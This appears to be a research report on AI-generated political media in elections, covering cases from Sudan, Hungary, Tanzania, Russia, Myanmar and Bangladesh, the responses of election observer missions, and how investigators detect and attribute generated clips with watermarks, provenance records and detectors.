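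Even in China, heavy-handed propaganda does not always deter protest. Yang and Zhu (2025), in *Twisted tongue*, surveyed 3,314 people in December 2022, just after the government abruptly abandoned its strict Covid controls. Heavy-handed messages in favour of reopening did not significantly reduce willingness to protest against a local lockdown. They made people more likely to think that such a protest was rightful, since the central government now seemed to agree with it. When participants read an equally forceful message defending the old policy before the one favouring reopening, their willingness to protest fell by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale. Yang and Zhu suggest that the government looked powerful because it reversed its position so confidently.

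Participants' opinion of the government's Covid record fell when they read two messages that contradicted each other, even when both were gently reasoned. In two large experiments reported in *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda*, Zhang and Liu (2025) found that entertaining propaganda did not strengthen emotional attachment to the Chinese government and put off people who wanted serious news. This is reason to doubt that generated songs about a leader make people more loyal, although Chinese state media and a fake Rihanna song are very different kinds of entertainment.

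### Real recordings mistaken for fakes in Sudan

Sudan's army has been at war with the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, since April 2023. In *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, Mohamed (2025) studied how people in Sudan responded to deepfakes and to genuine recordings that someone had called fake. She coded the most-liked replies to two posts on X.

In March 2024 the presenter Jonny Gould shared an AI-generated recording in which Burhan appeared to order attacks on civilians. Of 106 replies, 82.1% expressed distrust and 9.4% trust. The distrust figure does not measure how many people recognised the fake, because only 10.3% of the reasons for distrust concerned AI. People more often attacked Gould's motives, and some accepted the recording as genuine but defended what Burhan seemed to say.

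The other post came from Mubarak Ardol, a politician who claimed in July 2023 that an embarrassing recording of him was AI-generated. The recording was genuine. Of 105 replies, 91.4% rejected his claim and 1.9% accepted it. Many commenters thought AI at the time could not produce the recording's local slang, private jokes and overlapping voices. That argument has become weaker as voice generators have improved. Ardol's attempt to benefit from the liar's dividend apparently failed with these commenters, who already had a low opinion of him.

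A rumour about Hemedti was more successful. Early in the war, supporters of the army said that he was dead and that videos of him alive were fake. In a survey by the Sudanese fact-checking organisation Beam Reports, which Mohamed cites, 378 people had seen a video of him after hearing the rumour. Of these, 52.6% believed the video was real, and 47.4% distrusted it or were unsure. Many people wanted the rumour to be true, and a third of the larger sample said the news of his death had made them happy.

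Mohamed also reports two cases of official bodies sharing AI-generated material. Sudan's national television promoted a fake recording of Hemedti plotting with civilian politicians. A member of the public had made it with AI, and others had passed it off as authentic. The Sovereign Council, the country's ruling body, posted an AI-generated video of the Jebel Marra mountains on its official accounts. Neither case concerned an election, and Mohamed does not say whether the Council labelled its video.

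These comments are weak evidence of public opinion. People who reply to political posts differ from those who only read them, and X's algorithm influences who sees a post. Mohamed also counted both doubts about a recording and objections to its caption as distrust.

### Fear, exposure and unreliable votes

People who live under an authoritarian government may not answer surveys honestly. Huang asked about a "collective walk", a familiar Chinese code word for a protest, in an anonymous survey hosted in the United States. Such precautions help but cannot guarantee honest answers. Suppose 40% of people support a leader and half of the other 60% say they do out of fear. Measured support will be 70%. If a menacing video increases the share of opponents who lie from 50% to 60%, measured support will rise to 76% without anyone changing their mind.

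Propaganda can also make people feel safer saying what they already believe. Yang and Zhu acknowledge that this may explain their finding that official messages in favour of reopening increased support for it.

Researchers can hide individual answers with a list experiment. They ask half the participants how many of several harmless statements they agree with, and ask the other half the same question with a sensitive statement added. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.6, about 60% agree with the sensitive statement. The method needs a large sample and still relies on people trusting that their answers are safe.

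Comparing people who saw a clip with people who did not is unreliable for a different reason. A president's admirers are more likely to follow pages that praise him, so people who saw the clip would tend to support him more even if it had no effect. Randomly assigning people to watch the clip solves this problem, but it usually means paying them to watch something they might have ignored.

Election results measure persuasion better than survey answers do, but only where official figures broadly reflect the votes people cast. *Persistent Polarizing Effects of Persuasion* used official election data to study information campaigns in Turkey. The campaigns had no average effect on vote shares but polarised voters, and some switched to the incumbent, which the campaigners had not intended. If officials add ballots until a party reaches its target, the result will be the same whether or not its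 videos persuaded anyone. Fraud could also make the videos seem persuasive when they were not, because the most loyal local officials may both promote them and stuff the most ballots.

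## How election observers and international bodies have responded

Election observers are among the few outsiders who might find out whether officials invented votes. In Tanzania, observers rejected the 2025 election because of excluded candidates, violence and what they saw at polling stations. Observers in Hungary and Bangladesh documented AI-generated campaign material but based their overall verdicts mainly on other factors. Russia did not invite Europe's main observers in 2026. In Myanmar, monitors urged governments to reject the election held by the military.

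### What an observation mission does

An observation mission gathers information about the law, the campaign, the voting, the count and the handling of complaints, then publishes its judgement. It cannot annul a result or order anyone to correct one. The election and human rights office (ODIHR) of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which has 57 participating states, does much of this work in Europe. ODIHR's mission to Hungary arrived on 26 February 2026, more than six weeks before the vote, and left on 22 April. It published preliminary findings the day after the election and its final report on 30 November.

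The common standard is the *Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation* (2005). The African Union, the European Commission, International IDEA and the Asian Network for Free Elections (ANFREL) were among the first to endorse it, and 55 organisations have now done so, according to ACE Project, an online reference work on elections.

The Declaration requires missions to be impartial, to examine the periods before and after the vote as well as election day, and to publish their findings. The host country should invite them and let them move freely, meet whomever they choose and see every stage of the process. Under the Declaration's code of conduct, observers must base their conclusions on verifiable facts. An organisation should stay away if its presence would probably lend legitimacy to a plainly undemocratic election, or at least say publicly that its presence is not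 an endorsement.

Missions are much better at finding patterns of fraud than at checking a particular video. Suppose 28 teams, the number the African Union sent to Tanzania, each visit ten polling stations chosen at random, and that visible ballot stuffing takes place at 2% of stations. The chance that at least one team sees it is

1 − 0.98²⁸⁰ ≈ 99.7%

But if the country has 40,000 polling stations, the chance that a team visited the one in a disputed clip is 280/40,000, or 0.7%. The first figure is optimistic, because officials can wait to stuff ballots until the observers have left. When observers do see ballot stuffing, however, a government cannot dismiss their account as AI-generated video.

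### Monitoring a campaign online

Observation missions usually list accounts to monitor, save their posts, and record who posted what, in what tone, and with how much advertising. ODIHR published guidelines on observing campaigns on social networks in 2021, before anyone could generate a realistic video with sound from a written description. International IDEA's 2024 guide to AI in elections is mainly for the officials who run them. In election guidelines issued the same year, the European Commission asked the largest platforms to label generated content, but those guidelines are not meant for observers.

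The African Union's standards are older still. Its mission to Tanzania listed the instruments it applied, and the most recent with a date was a 2007 charter.

Election observation missions have begun to record AI-generated media. The EU's observers in Bangladesh counted AI-generated items and noted which parties the items favoured. ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) on Hungary describes two clips in detail, including who posted them and whether the posts disclosed the use of AI, but gives no such count.

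### Hungary: generated media in the findings

The Hungarian statement deals with AI explicitly. ODIHR's analysts followed 99 political actors on Facebook and Instagram and observed generative AI used "for purposes of domestic disinformation and to discredit political opponents". They mentioned videos about Tisza's alleged plans to raise taxes and bring back conscription, and concluded that such material reinforced fear-mongering about an opposition victory. The mission's interviewees were more worried about manipulation by domestic politicians and media than about foreign interference.

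Other accounts differ on whether Fidesz labelled its video of a soldier's execution as AI-generated. ODIHR found that both this video and Viktor Orbán's version of the telephone call were labelled in the posts. But Fidesz had published the execution video eight days before the mission arrived and may have added the label during that time.

Orbán's post carried a label, but the pro-Fidesz group NEM shared a copy without one, so the label did not reach people who saw that copy. Observers therefore need to record labels separately for each copy of a clip, with the date they checked.

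Hungarian voters had few places to complain about social media content. The National Election Commission received 62 such complaints, 14 of them about a single AI-generated video. The media authority, which enforces EU platform rules, had no legal duty to look for disinformation. It expected people to complain to the platform first and did not report accepting any complaints during the election period. ODIHR called the authorities' co-ordination inadequate and noted that they had done little to teach voters about manipulated content.

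The mission depended on companies for information about coordinated networks. In February, TikTok had announced the removal of 107 accounts based in Hungary, with a combined following of about 37,000, that amplified criticism of Tisza. It had also removed 45 accounts based in Ukraine that targeted European politicians, including Orbán. Google and X reported no large-scale manipulation to the mission. Facebook, by far the most popular platform in Hungary, did not respond to the mission's request for a meeting.

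None of this was decisive for ODIHR's conclusion that there was "no level playing field", which rested on the misuse of public office, biased media coverage and weak rules on campaign money. The observers rated voting positively in 99% of the polling stations they visited. The ten key recommendations in ODIHR's November announcement cover subjects such as constituency boundaries, state resources and media ownership, and none mentions AI or online platforms.

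The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly sent a mission to observe the same election, its first to Hungary since the country joined the Council in 1990, according to *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (Hispán, 2026). A citizens' election report on the website of Political Capital (2026) also notes "extensive use of artificial intelligence" in the campaign. Domestic groups monitored the election without official standing at polling stations because Hungarian law does not provide for non-partisan citizen observers.

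### Tanzania: a verdict that did not need AI

The African Union (2025) sent 72 observers to Tanzania, led by Mokgweetsi Masisi, a former president of Botswana. They visited 17 regions. The government prevented them from meeting some people they wanted to see, and the protests and internet shutdown stopped them from finishing their work at some polling stations. The shutdown lasted until the mission left on 3 November.

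The African Union's observer mission in Tanzania objected to the exclusion of the main challengers, the president's power to appoint every member of the election commission, and a constitutional ban on challenging the presidential result in court. In its section on the media, the mission described blocked platforms, banned outlets and bias towards the ruling party, but did not mention AI. Its observers also saw ballot stuffing, and the mission concluded that the election "did not comply with AU principles", according to Reuters' *Tanzania elections violated democratic values, AU observers say* (2025).

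The Southern African Development Community (SADC), a regional bloc that includes Tanzania, had reached a similar verdict two days earlier. ZimLive reports that its 80 observers worked in 27 of the country's 31 regions and complained of harassment. They concluded that in most areas "voters could not express their democratic will", according to Citizen Digital's *SADC poll observers term Tanzania elections flawed, voters denied democratic will*. The reported grounds were arrests, violence, the internet shutdown and self-censorship by media that feared losing their licences.

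These verdicts matter for the dispute over Tanzania's videos, although neither is known to discuss a particular clip. The government could attack CNN for working remotely from phone footage, but that criticism does not apply to the observers it had invited, who saw ballot stuffing in person. Their evidence covers the conduct of the vote and does not establish who fired the shots in Arusha or how many people died.

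The government could still quote international approval. The chair of the African Union Commission, the organisation's secretariat, had congratulated President Samia Suluhu Hassan four days before the observers published their findings, as Verfassungsblog's *Tanzania and the African Union’s Blind Spots on Democratic Backsliding* (2025) recounts. Zimbabwe's president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, also congratulated her, though his country is a member of SADC. Observer missions take days to write their reports, so congratulations will usually come first unless leaders agree to wait.

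### Russia: choosing the observers

Russia did not invite the OSCE to observe its Duma election in September 2026. ODIHR's *Russian Federation continues to violate international commitments in a worrying pattern* (2026), a press release issued six weeks before the vote, says that Russian authorities gave no substantive reply when the office tried to arrange a preparatory visit. They had not invited the OSCE to the 2024 presidential election either, and their restrictions kept it away from the 2021 Duma election. The release criticizes the lack of scrutiny, the exclusion of people whom the state calls "foreign agents" and new limits on parties' representatives at polling stations, but it does not mention AI.

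Vedomosti's *ЦИК пригласил на сентябрьские выборы 12 международных миссий* (2026) reports that Russia's Central Election Commission invited 12 international observer missions. The Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, sent one led by its deputy secretary general, according to the CIS Interparliamentary Assembly's *CIS Observer Mission for Russia State Duma Elections* (2026).

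In January the ruling party, United Russia, also announced a "network of professional international observers" based on agreements with friendly foreign parties, starting with the Serbian People's Party. The European Platform for Democratic Elections (EPDE) calls this fake observation in *Putin’s Party to Institutionalize Fake Election Observation Ahead of 2026 Duma “Elections”* (2026). EPDE campaigns for independent monitoring and is not neutral about a rival network, but its objection is sound, because a party that selects the observers is in effect choosing who will judge an election it is trying to win.

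The lack of an OSCE mission does not prove fraud. The United States did not invite the OSCE to its 2026 midterm elections either, as ODIHR (2026) noted with regret on 23 September. In Russia, though, domestic observers could not replace the mission, because the citizens' movement Golos, which had monitored elections there for years, had dissolved under state pressure. Officials had already removed the two best-known alternatives to official sources when they told Russians to rely only on those sources about alleged violations.

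Only outside monitors and volunteers remained. Russian Election Monitor's *Statement on the Russian election 2026* (2026), published the day after voting ended, cites about 217 reports of coercion and administrative abuse on an online map of violations. A separate project, Na Ravnykh, counted 74 cases of people being pressed to vote. Because these reports come from people who chose to come forward, they show that coercion took place in many institutions but not how common it was.

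### Myanmar: refusing to endorse

Myanmar's military seized power in February 2021 and justified the coup by alleging fraud in the November 2020 election, which the National League for Democracy had won by a landslide. The military held its own election in three phases in December 2025 and January 2026. On 3 April the new parliament made the coup's leader, Min Aung Hlaing, president.

In the Special Advisory Council for Myanmar's *Old Generals, New Clothes* (2026), ANFREL and a group of international experts found that voting in this election took place in only 42% of the country's territory, under laws that barred real competition and favoured the military's party. The military had also used widespread violence against civilians. The report urges governments to reject the outcome and avoid anything that might legitimise the new government. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations, to which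 Myanmar belongs, sent no observers as a bloc and did not endorse the election.

The report is advocacy as well as assessment. It describes the resistance movement as the only legitimate way forward and recommends financial and material support for it. Readers who distrust its tone can still check its main facts. The 42% figure refers to territory, which could contain a much larger or smaller share of the population.

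When observers refuse to monitor an election, nobody independent is in the polling station to record what happens. Myanmar's 2020 election shows how useful such a record can be. After the vote, the military's party and others filed 287 complaints, and the military demanded information from the election commission, then detained its members before they could rule. The military has since claimed that up to 30% of the entries on the voter lists were fraudulent, without producing compelling evidence. ANFREL and other monitors had observed the election and could contradict that claim from what they had seen.

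The military was able to invent a story of fraud without AI. Claims about voter lists were enough because it had the soldiers to act on them. The main arguments against the 2025–26 election, summarised at the start of the report, also do not involve AI-generated media.

Platforms had acted against the military's propaganda years earlier. Facebook banned the military's official accounts within weeks of the coup, and YouTube removed five military-run television channels in March 2021, but the military kept its domestic broadcasters.

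The best-known argument about deepfakes in Myanmar also dates from March 2021, when a military channel broadcast a recording of Phyo Min Thein, the detained former chief minister of Yangon, accusing the deposed leader Aung San Suu Kyi of corruption. His voice sounded wrong, and many people declared the video a deepfake after an online detector flagged it. Specialists thought it more likely that the video was a poor recording of a prisoner speaking under duress, which would still give viewers reason to distrust what he said.

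| Observer | Election | Main grounds for its assessment | Generated media |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIHR | Hungary 2026 | Misuse of office, biased media, campaign finance | Criticised, with two clips described |
| EU mission | Bangladesh 2026 | Genuine competition, voting broadly in order | 173 items counted |
| African Union | Tanzania 2025 | Exclusion, internet shutdown, ballot stuffing | Absent from its section on the media |
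| SADC | Tanzania 2025 | Arrests, violence, restricted media | Not among the reported grounds |
| ODIHR | Russia 2026 | No invitation, so no assessment of the vote | Not mentioned in its press release |
| ANFREL and the Special Advisory Council for Myanmar | Myanmar 2025–26 | Limited territory, barred competition, violence | Not among the main grounds |

### Closed channels

Much political material travels through private messages, which election observers cannot see. Young people in Cameroon, for example, rely heavily on WhatsApp, whose messages are encrypted. A mission that monitors only public Facebook pages would miss a deepfake that spreads through family WhatsApp groups.

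Larger samples do not solve this. If analysts drew 3,000 public posts at random and found no generated video of ballot stuffing, they could be 95% confident that such videos made up less than about 0.1% (3/3,000) of all public posts. That estimate would not cover private groups. Most missions could not make it from their own samples, because they choose accounts for their importance rather than at random. A list of known politicians can also miss obscure public pages, such as the one that aimed war videos at a single Hungarian constituency.

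Missions could ask volunteers to forward suspicious messages. This would provide examples but not a representative sample, and it could endanger people in a country like Tanzania. A better-documented public record would still be useful because it covers the accounts for which parties and officials are most clearly responsible. If a clip is missing from their sample, observers should not conclude that few voters saw it.

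### When the state decides what is fake

The more serious danger is that governments will answer calls to fight disinformation by punishing their critics. In Russia, many candidates who challenged United Russia in single-member districts lost their places on the ballot during the campaign. Russian Election Monitor attributes this mainly to fines under "extremism" provisions and criminal cases over "fake news" and "discrediting the army".

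The Hungarian case is less severe but awkward for observers. ODIHR criticised the authorities for doing too little about disinformation, but it also recorded how the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Orbán's government had created in 2023, used the term. In March 2026 the office described news reports of planned Russian interference as foreign-backed disinformation, and in April it blamed foreign intelligence services. According to Hungary's Constitutional Court, the office could not issue binding decisions. An office with that power might have satisfied a demand for action while making journalists' work much harder.

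In March 2025 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which oversees the continent's main human rights treaty, adopted a non-binding resolution on information integrity. The resolution called for guidelines to help states monitor whether technology companies support independent fact-checking. It places responsibility on companies instead of on people who share a video.

It is weakened by its reliance on states to do the monitoring. A government that has just denied real footage is a poor judge of whether a platform's fact-checkers are independent. The Commission's 2019 declaration on freedom of expression offers some protection by calling on states to repeal laws that make publishing false news a crime. The same year, the East African Court of Justice ruled that parts of Tanzania's media law, including offences concerning false information, violated the East African Community's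 treaty. In 2025, Tanzanian officials were still threatening people who shared videos of the protests.

Observers can ask for disclosure rules without asking for a ban on falsehood. These rules would require parties to label AI-generated scenes, keep copies of their advertisements and name whoever paid for them. They would apply to people seeking power, and a court could check whether they complied. Unlike a ban, they would not let a ministry decide that a video of a morgue is false and prosecute the person who posted it.

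## How investigators identify generated material and trace its source

Investigators who examine a disputed election clip have to find out whether AI generated it, who was behind it, and whether the event it shows took place. Answering one of these questions often does little to answer the others. Software can help identify generated files, but it makes mistakes, which officials can exploit to dismiss real footage. Tracing a clip to a government usually takes other evidence, such as leaked documents or an AI company's records.

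### Generated pictures of real events

Fact-checkers at Dismislab examined dozens of claims between 10 and 12 February 2026, the last days of Bangladesh's election campaign and polling day. Four of them show that a file's origin can reveal little about the event.

| Material | AI-generated | What users said it showed | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of weapons in Faridpur | Yes | The army had found weapons there | Security forces had found weapons in a pond on 7 February |
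| Video of a candidate, Ataur Rahman Khan Angur | Yes | He had left the race | He was still running |
| Video of stolen ballot boxes in Rajshahi | No | An attack on a polling station | The army had held a drill in another district |
| Video of a man detained with 700,000 taka | No | A BNP agent's arrest | The man was a polling official and a Jamaat activist |

A perfect AI detector would have classified all four files correctly but still misled anyone who used it to judge the claims. Dismislab settled the ballot-box claim by matching the clip to a nearly 11-minute live broadcast of the drill. For the claim that Angur had withdrawn, it used an AI check and also found videos in which he said he had not.

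Some files are partly real. Someone used AI to enlarge the crowd in a video of an Awami League rally, and the video drew nearly 400,000 views. Munmun, another Dismislab researcher, found earlier versions by searching the internet for still frames from the video. The rally may have taken place with far fewer people, so the labels "real" and "fake" don't fit such a clip well.

### Checking an invented voter

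Dismislab studied the Facebook page Uttorbongo Television and found visual errors in its AI-generated clips. The page's first AI-generated political clip showed an elderly woman who supported Jamaat-e-Islami. Dismislab's researchers noticed that she never blinked and that the folds beside her mouth disappeared as she spoke, according to Jago News' *Humans who never lived now shape public opinion in Bangladesh’s politics*. In the page's most popular clip, a three-wheeled taxi behind a fruit seller changed into an impossible shape, and a signboard carried meaningless Bangla letters.

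Video models produce such errors because they generate plausible shapes without reliably keeping track of what a sign spells or how many fingers a hand has. A person who blinks 15 times a minute would blink twice in eight seconds on average. If blinks came at random, the chance of seeing none in that time would be e⁻², or about 14%, so the lack of a blink in a short clip is weak evidence that the clip was generated. A sign whose letters change on camera is much stronger evidence.

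Cuts can also help investigators identify generated video. Islam and Abrar found that the scene changed every eight seconds in two other videos of invented voters. Google's Veo 3 generated clips of up to eight seconds, so a longer video had to combine several. In *Viral police officer’s statement about election survey is AI-generated*, Tabassum examined a 16-second video for Dismislab in which a supposed police officer announced an election survey. At the eight-second mark, the lettering on the wall changed from "BANNNICH POLICE" to different nonsense, and a nameplate appeared. This suggests that someone had joined two clips, though it does not prove which model made them.

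Dismislab then uploaded material from Uttorbongo Television to Google's detector for SynthID, the hidden watermark that Google's AI tools add to their output. The detector found the watermark and indicated that AI had created or edited both the sound and the picture. The researchers also used DeepFake-o-meter, a University at Buffalo platform that runs several detection programs on the same file and gives a probability from each. Neither Jago News nor Rabbi reports those probabilities, so the watermark is the strongest technical evidence in their accounts.

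Investigators still had to check what the people in the clips said. They could not fact-check the fruit seller's opinion of the BNP, but the clip falsely implied that a real fruit seller held it. The disabled woman in another clip alleged that BNP leaders had charged her for a benefit card and threatened her when she asked for her money back. The investigative outlet The Dissent found that this clip was AI-generated and apparently used the face of Rikta, the Rana Plaza survivor. Prothom Alo's *AI-generated videos spread disinformation online, authorities yet to act* reached a similar conclusion.

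These checks showed that the witness was invented but did not rule out that a BNP leader had demanded such a payment. Testing that would have required a name, a place or a record of an application. The police officer's survey was easier to test. Tabassum looked for reports of it and found none, which is good evidence against it because journalists would almost certainly have covered a police forecast of the election result.

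### How a hidden watermark works, and how it fails

One simple kind of watermark makes some pixels slightly brighter and others slightly darker, in a pattern that only the watermark's owner knows. To find it, a program compares the picture with the pattern and calculates how well they match. The strength of the match, in standard deviations above what chance would produce, is roughly

z = α√n / σ

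where α is the change to each pixel, n the number of pixels and σ the ordinary variation in brightness. With a change of 1 brightness level, a million pixels and a variation of 50, z is 20, which is practically impossible by chance. If someone crops the picture to a hundredth of its size, z falls to 2. If compression then removes half of the remaining pattern, z falls to 1, and the program can no longer tell the mark from noise.

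Google trained SynthID's neural networks to withstand ordinary editing, so SynthID should last longer than this simple pattern. Siwei Lyu, who directs the Buffalo laboratory behind DeepFake-o-meter, told the Indian fact-checking outlet BOOM that SynthID should provide strong authentication of images from Google's tools, but warned that determined attackers might eventually break it.

A missing watermark proves very little, even if nobody has tried to remove one, because other companies' models don't use Google's watermark and many freely downloadable models add none. Visible logos are even less reliable. Annie Lab's *AI video made with Google model confused internet users* (2025) describes a fake television report from Mexico City that still had Veo's logo in one corner, but a user could have cropped the logo out in seconds.

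The presence of a watermark can also mislead. VERA Files found Google's SynthID watermark throughout nearly all the audio in a Philippine clip about cash aid for disabled people. That identifies the source of the sound, but the pictures need a separate check. SynthID can indicate editing as well as generation, so someone could run a real photograph of ballot stuffing through an AI editor and cite the watermark as proof that the scene was invented. Investigators should therefore look for an earlier copy without the mark.

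A watermark also helps only if someone looks for it. Islam and Abrar reviewed 181 AI-generated election videos on seven YouTube channels and found that about 94% had no label. None of the 50 they found on TikTok were labeled. Google owns YouTube and could probably have automatically detected any of the 181 made with its own models, but Islam and Abrar do not report how many were.

### Provenance records

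A provenance record is signed data attached to a file that states how the file was made and changed. Adobe, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others support the main standard, C2PA. A camera or an AI tool calculates a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody changes the file without updating the record, the fingerprint no longer matches the file.

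A provenance record attached to a file is much stronger evidence than an untrained viewer's impression, but it is easily lost. Many platforms and messaging apps remove attached data when they process a file, and a screenshot does not copy it. Most phones do not create provenance records, so most genuine footage from Tanzania or Russia would have none, and a missing record is not a sign of forgery.

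A valid digital signature does not prove that a scene was genuine, because a camera will sign a picture of actors stuffing ballots or of a screen showing a generated video. The details of device, time and place stored with an image can also help police find the witness who filmed it. The standard does not require a photographer's name, but witnesses in a country where men check hospital staff's phones for pictures have good reason to remove all of this data.

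### What a detector measures

Detectors are useful for files that have neither a watermark nor a provenance record. Developers train a detector on many real and generated examples until it can separate them by small statistical differences, such as patterns of noise or unnatural movement between frames. The detector then scores a new file, and the user chooses the score above which to treat it as generated.

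A detector's score depends on how closely the new file resembles its training examples. Repeated compression can erase the fine patterns that reveal a generated clip, or blur a real face until it looks artificial. New models leave different traces, and Lyu acknowledged that his team found it hard to keep up. Voice detectors are trained mainly on English and a few other major languages, so error rates measured on those languages may not hold for Bangla or Swahili. The University at Buffalo's *DeepFake-o-meter* carries a warning that its detection methods are research prototypes and may not always be accurate or consistent. A probable false alarm from an online detector contributed to the deepfake dispute in Myanmar in 2021.

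Hive Moderation, a commercial detector, gave the video of the police officer a 98% likelihood of being AI-generated. This means there was a 2% chance that the video was real only if the tool's scores were accurate for similar videos and generated clips were about as common among them as in the material used to set those scores. The meaningless lettering and the missing survey are therefore important support for the verdict.

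### Why most flagged clips may be real

Suppose 50 of 1,000 election clips are generated, and a detector catches 90% of generated clips but wrongly flags 10% of real ones. It flags 45 of the generated clips and 95 of the 950 real ones. Only 45 of the 140 flagged clips, or 32%, are generated.

The result depends heavily on how common generated clips are to begin with.

| Share of clips that are generated | Fakes flagged | Real clips flagged | Chance that a flagged clip is generated |
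|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 12% | 108 | 88 | 55% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |

The 12% in the table is the share of AI-generated items among the false election claims that Raso collected in Bangladesh, all of which fact-checkers had already debunked. The share among all election clips was probably lower, because they include a lot of ordinary footage that nobody disputed. More than half of the debunked items were graphics imitating news outlets, and a video detector would not have helped with those.

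The same detector's negative results are much more reliable than its positive ones. Of the 860 clips it does not flag, only five, or 0.6%, are generated. With a watermark check, positive results are the more reliable ones. If half of the fakes carry a readable mark and the check wrongly finds one in only one of every 1,000 real clips, it flags 25 fakes and about one real clip. It misses the other 25 fakes, but a positive result is right about 96% of the time.

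A government that wants to discredit a real video could also run it through several detectors and publish only a result that flags it as generated. If ten independent tools each have a 10% chance of wrongly flagging the video, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real detectors often share training data, so their errors would overlap and the chance would be lower, but anyone who cites a score should say which other tools they tried.

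The consequences can be serious when the law gives officials power over generated media. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026) describes a case in San Luis Potosí, a Mexican state that had made it a crime to intentionally spread AI-generated disinformation. In May 2026, the authorities arrested two online journalists, apparently for reporting on a video in which a gang accused the governor of corruption. The governor said the video was AI-generated. In India, rules introduced in February 2026 give platforms three hours to remove content that officials flag, which leaves little time for the kind of check Dismislab carried out.

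### From an account to its owner

Attribution begins with the accounts that posted a clip. Uttorbongo Television's page information listed its previous names and seven administrators in Bangladesh. This showed where the administrators were and that they had used the page for other purposes, but not who had paid them. Uttorbongo Television and another pro-Jamaat page, Haque Television, both told The Daily Star (2026) that they had no political ties.

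A clip's subject also does not reliably indicate its maker's motive. One fake video showed Zaima Rahman, the daughter of the BNP leader, promising 20,000 taka to viewers who left their phone numbers in the comments, and many did. The Philippine cash-aid clip came with links to shopping sites. Both clips looked political but probably came from people seeking money or personal data.

Investigators find coordinated networks by looking for unusual features that many accounts share, such as identical comments, creation dates and posting times. The Daily Star's *1,369 pro-AL bots commenting on Facebook* describes a Dismislab investigation that began with a political comment under an unrelated article about the hidden codes that colour printers leave on paper. The researchers found 1,369 fake accounts that praised the Awami League and attacked its opponents. The accounts were still discussing an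 election months after it had ended.

The method needs several independent features to be reliable. If one ordinary account in 100 matches the network on each of three unrelated features, only one in a million matches on all three. But on a platform with 50 million accounts, about 50 innocent ones would still match.

Even a well-documented network may have no central organiser. Raqib Naik, head of the US-based Center for the Study of Organized Hate, told AFP that his organisation had tracked "coordinated Indian disinformation" about violence against Hindus in Bangladesh. Malay Mail reports that the center counted more than 700,000 posts from over 170,000 accounts on X, and that more than 90% of the content came from India. That is an average of about four posts per account in well over a year, which is consistent with a campaign that many ordinary users joined.

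To link websites whose owners hide their connection, investigators compare servers, registration details, and advertising or analytics accounts. Thousands of unrelated sites can use the same server, so a shared server is weak evidence. A shared advertising account is stronger because the income from both sites goes to the same place. Even then, investigators may identify only a contractor, as happened with the Argentine firm behind Hispan Online's fake Venezuelan newscasts.

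Leaked documents can give investigators information that they could not get by analyzing posts, such as the salaries and phone numbers in the Rwandan government spokesperson's spreadsheet. But investigators still have to connect a document to particular accounts, and the document may be fake. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that Russian operatives used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. A journalist who receives a convincing payroll file should call the people listed in it, as the reporters in Rwanda did.

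### What AI companies can see

An AI company can see evidence that outsiders cannot, including a user's prompts, unpublished drafts and an account's apparent location. OpenAI used such records to confirm the Clemson researchers' suspicions about ChatGPT's use in Rwanda, a rare case involving propaganda about a government's own election.

OpenAI's records revealed even more in a Russian case from October 2026. Operatives had used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their bosses, and those reports exposed campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia, according to Huo (2026) in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the Russian campaign "Dark Clark" and describes a second campaign, from Iran, that used invented journalists to plant articles.

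Part of the Russian operation was a fake institute, the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. It recruited local people who apparently did not know who was behind it. Antoniuk reports that much of what it published was their own research rather than AI-generated text, so a detector would have correctly classified much of its work as human-written. Investigators identified the operation through its operators' behaviour.

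OpenAI had conducted a similar investigation in August. Its report *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) explains how an inquiry into AI-generated posts led to the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel. The institute's website contained copied academic work and a "sovereignty" index that flattered Russia. The campaign seems to have reached few people.

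These two Russian campaigns and the Iranian one targeted foreign audiences, so they are evidence of how states use AI abroad. They do not show that the same governments used ChatGPT in their own elections.

A company can search only its own records. If a propagandist writes a script with ChatGPT, generates the video with Veo and translates it with a downloaded model, OpenAI has a record of the script and Google has a record of the video, but nobody outside the operation has a record of the translation. A government that runs a downloaded model on its own computers leaves no record with the developer. Published cases therefore overrepresent operators who used large commercial services and were careless.

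Outsiders usually cannot inspect the company records behind these findings, and the companies may have an interest in the subject. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, describes accounts, likely from China, that blamed AI data centres for higher electricity prices. OpenAI depends on those data centres. Its finding may still be right, but it would be more convincing if an independent researcher with access to the evidence confirmed it.

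### What Freedom House counted

In its 2023 survey of internet freedom in 70 countries, the American organisation Freedom House counted 47 governments that used paid or directed commentators to manipulate online discussion. Many people misquote this as the number of governments using AI, but the commentators could have been people typing their own messages.

The survey's count for AI-generated political fakes was much lower, at 16 or more countries, and it was not limited to authoritarian governments. Gizmodo's *Generative AI Is the Newest Tool in the Dictator's Handbook* attributes the fakes to "political leaders", but its examples include Imran Khan, then in opposition in Pakistan, and Donald Trump and Ron DeSantis, who were competing for the Republican nomination.

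Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* lists paid commenters and misleading AI-generated content as separate methods of manipulation, alongside fake news sites and influencers with undisclosed government ties. It also found that manipulation of online information had worsened more consistently over 15 years than any of the other 20 conditions it measures, a trend that began long before generative video.

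The 2026 edition covers only 38 countries because Freedom House paused its work on 34 others. Vesteinsson's overview does not include a new count of governments using AI-generated media. A total from 38 countries would not be comparable with the 2023 figure unless Freedom House recalculated that figure for the same 38.
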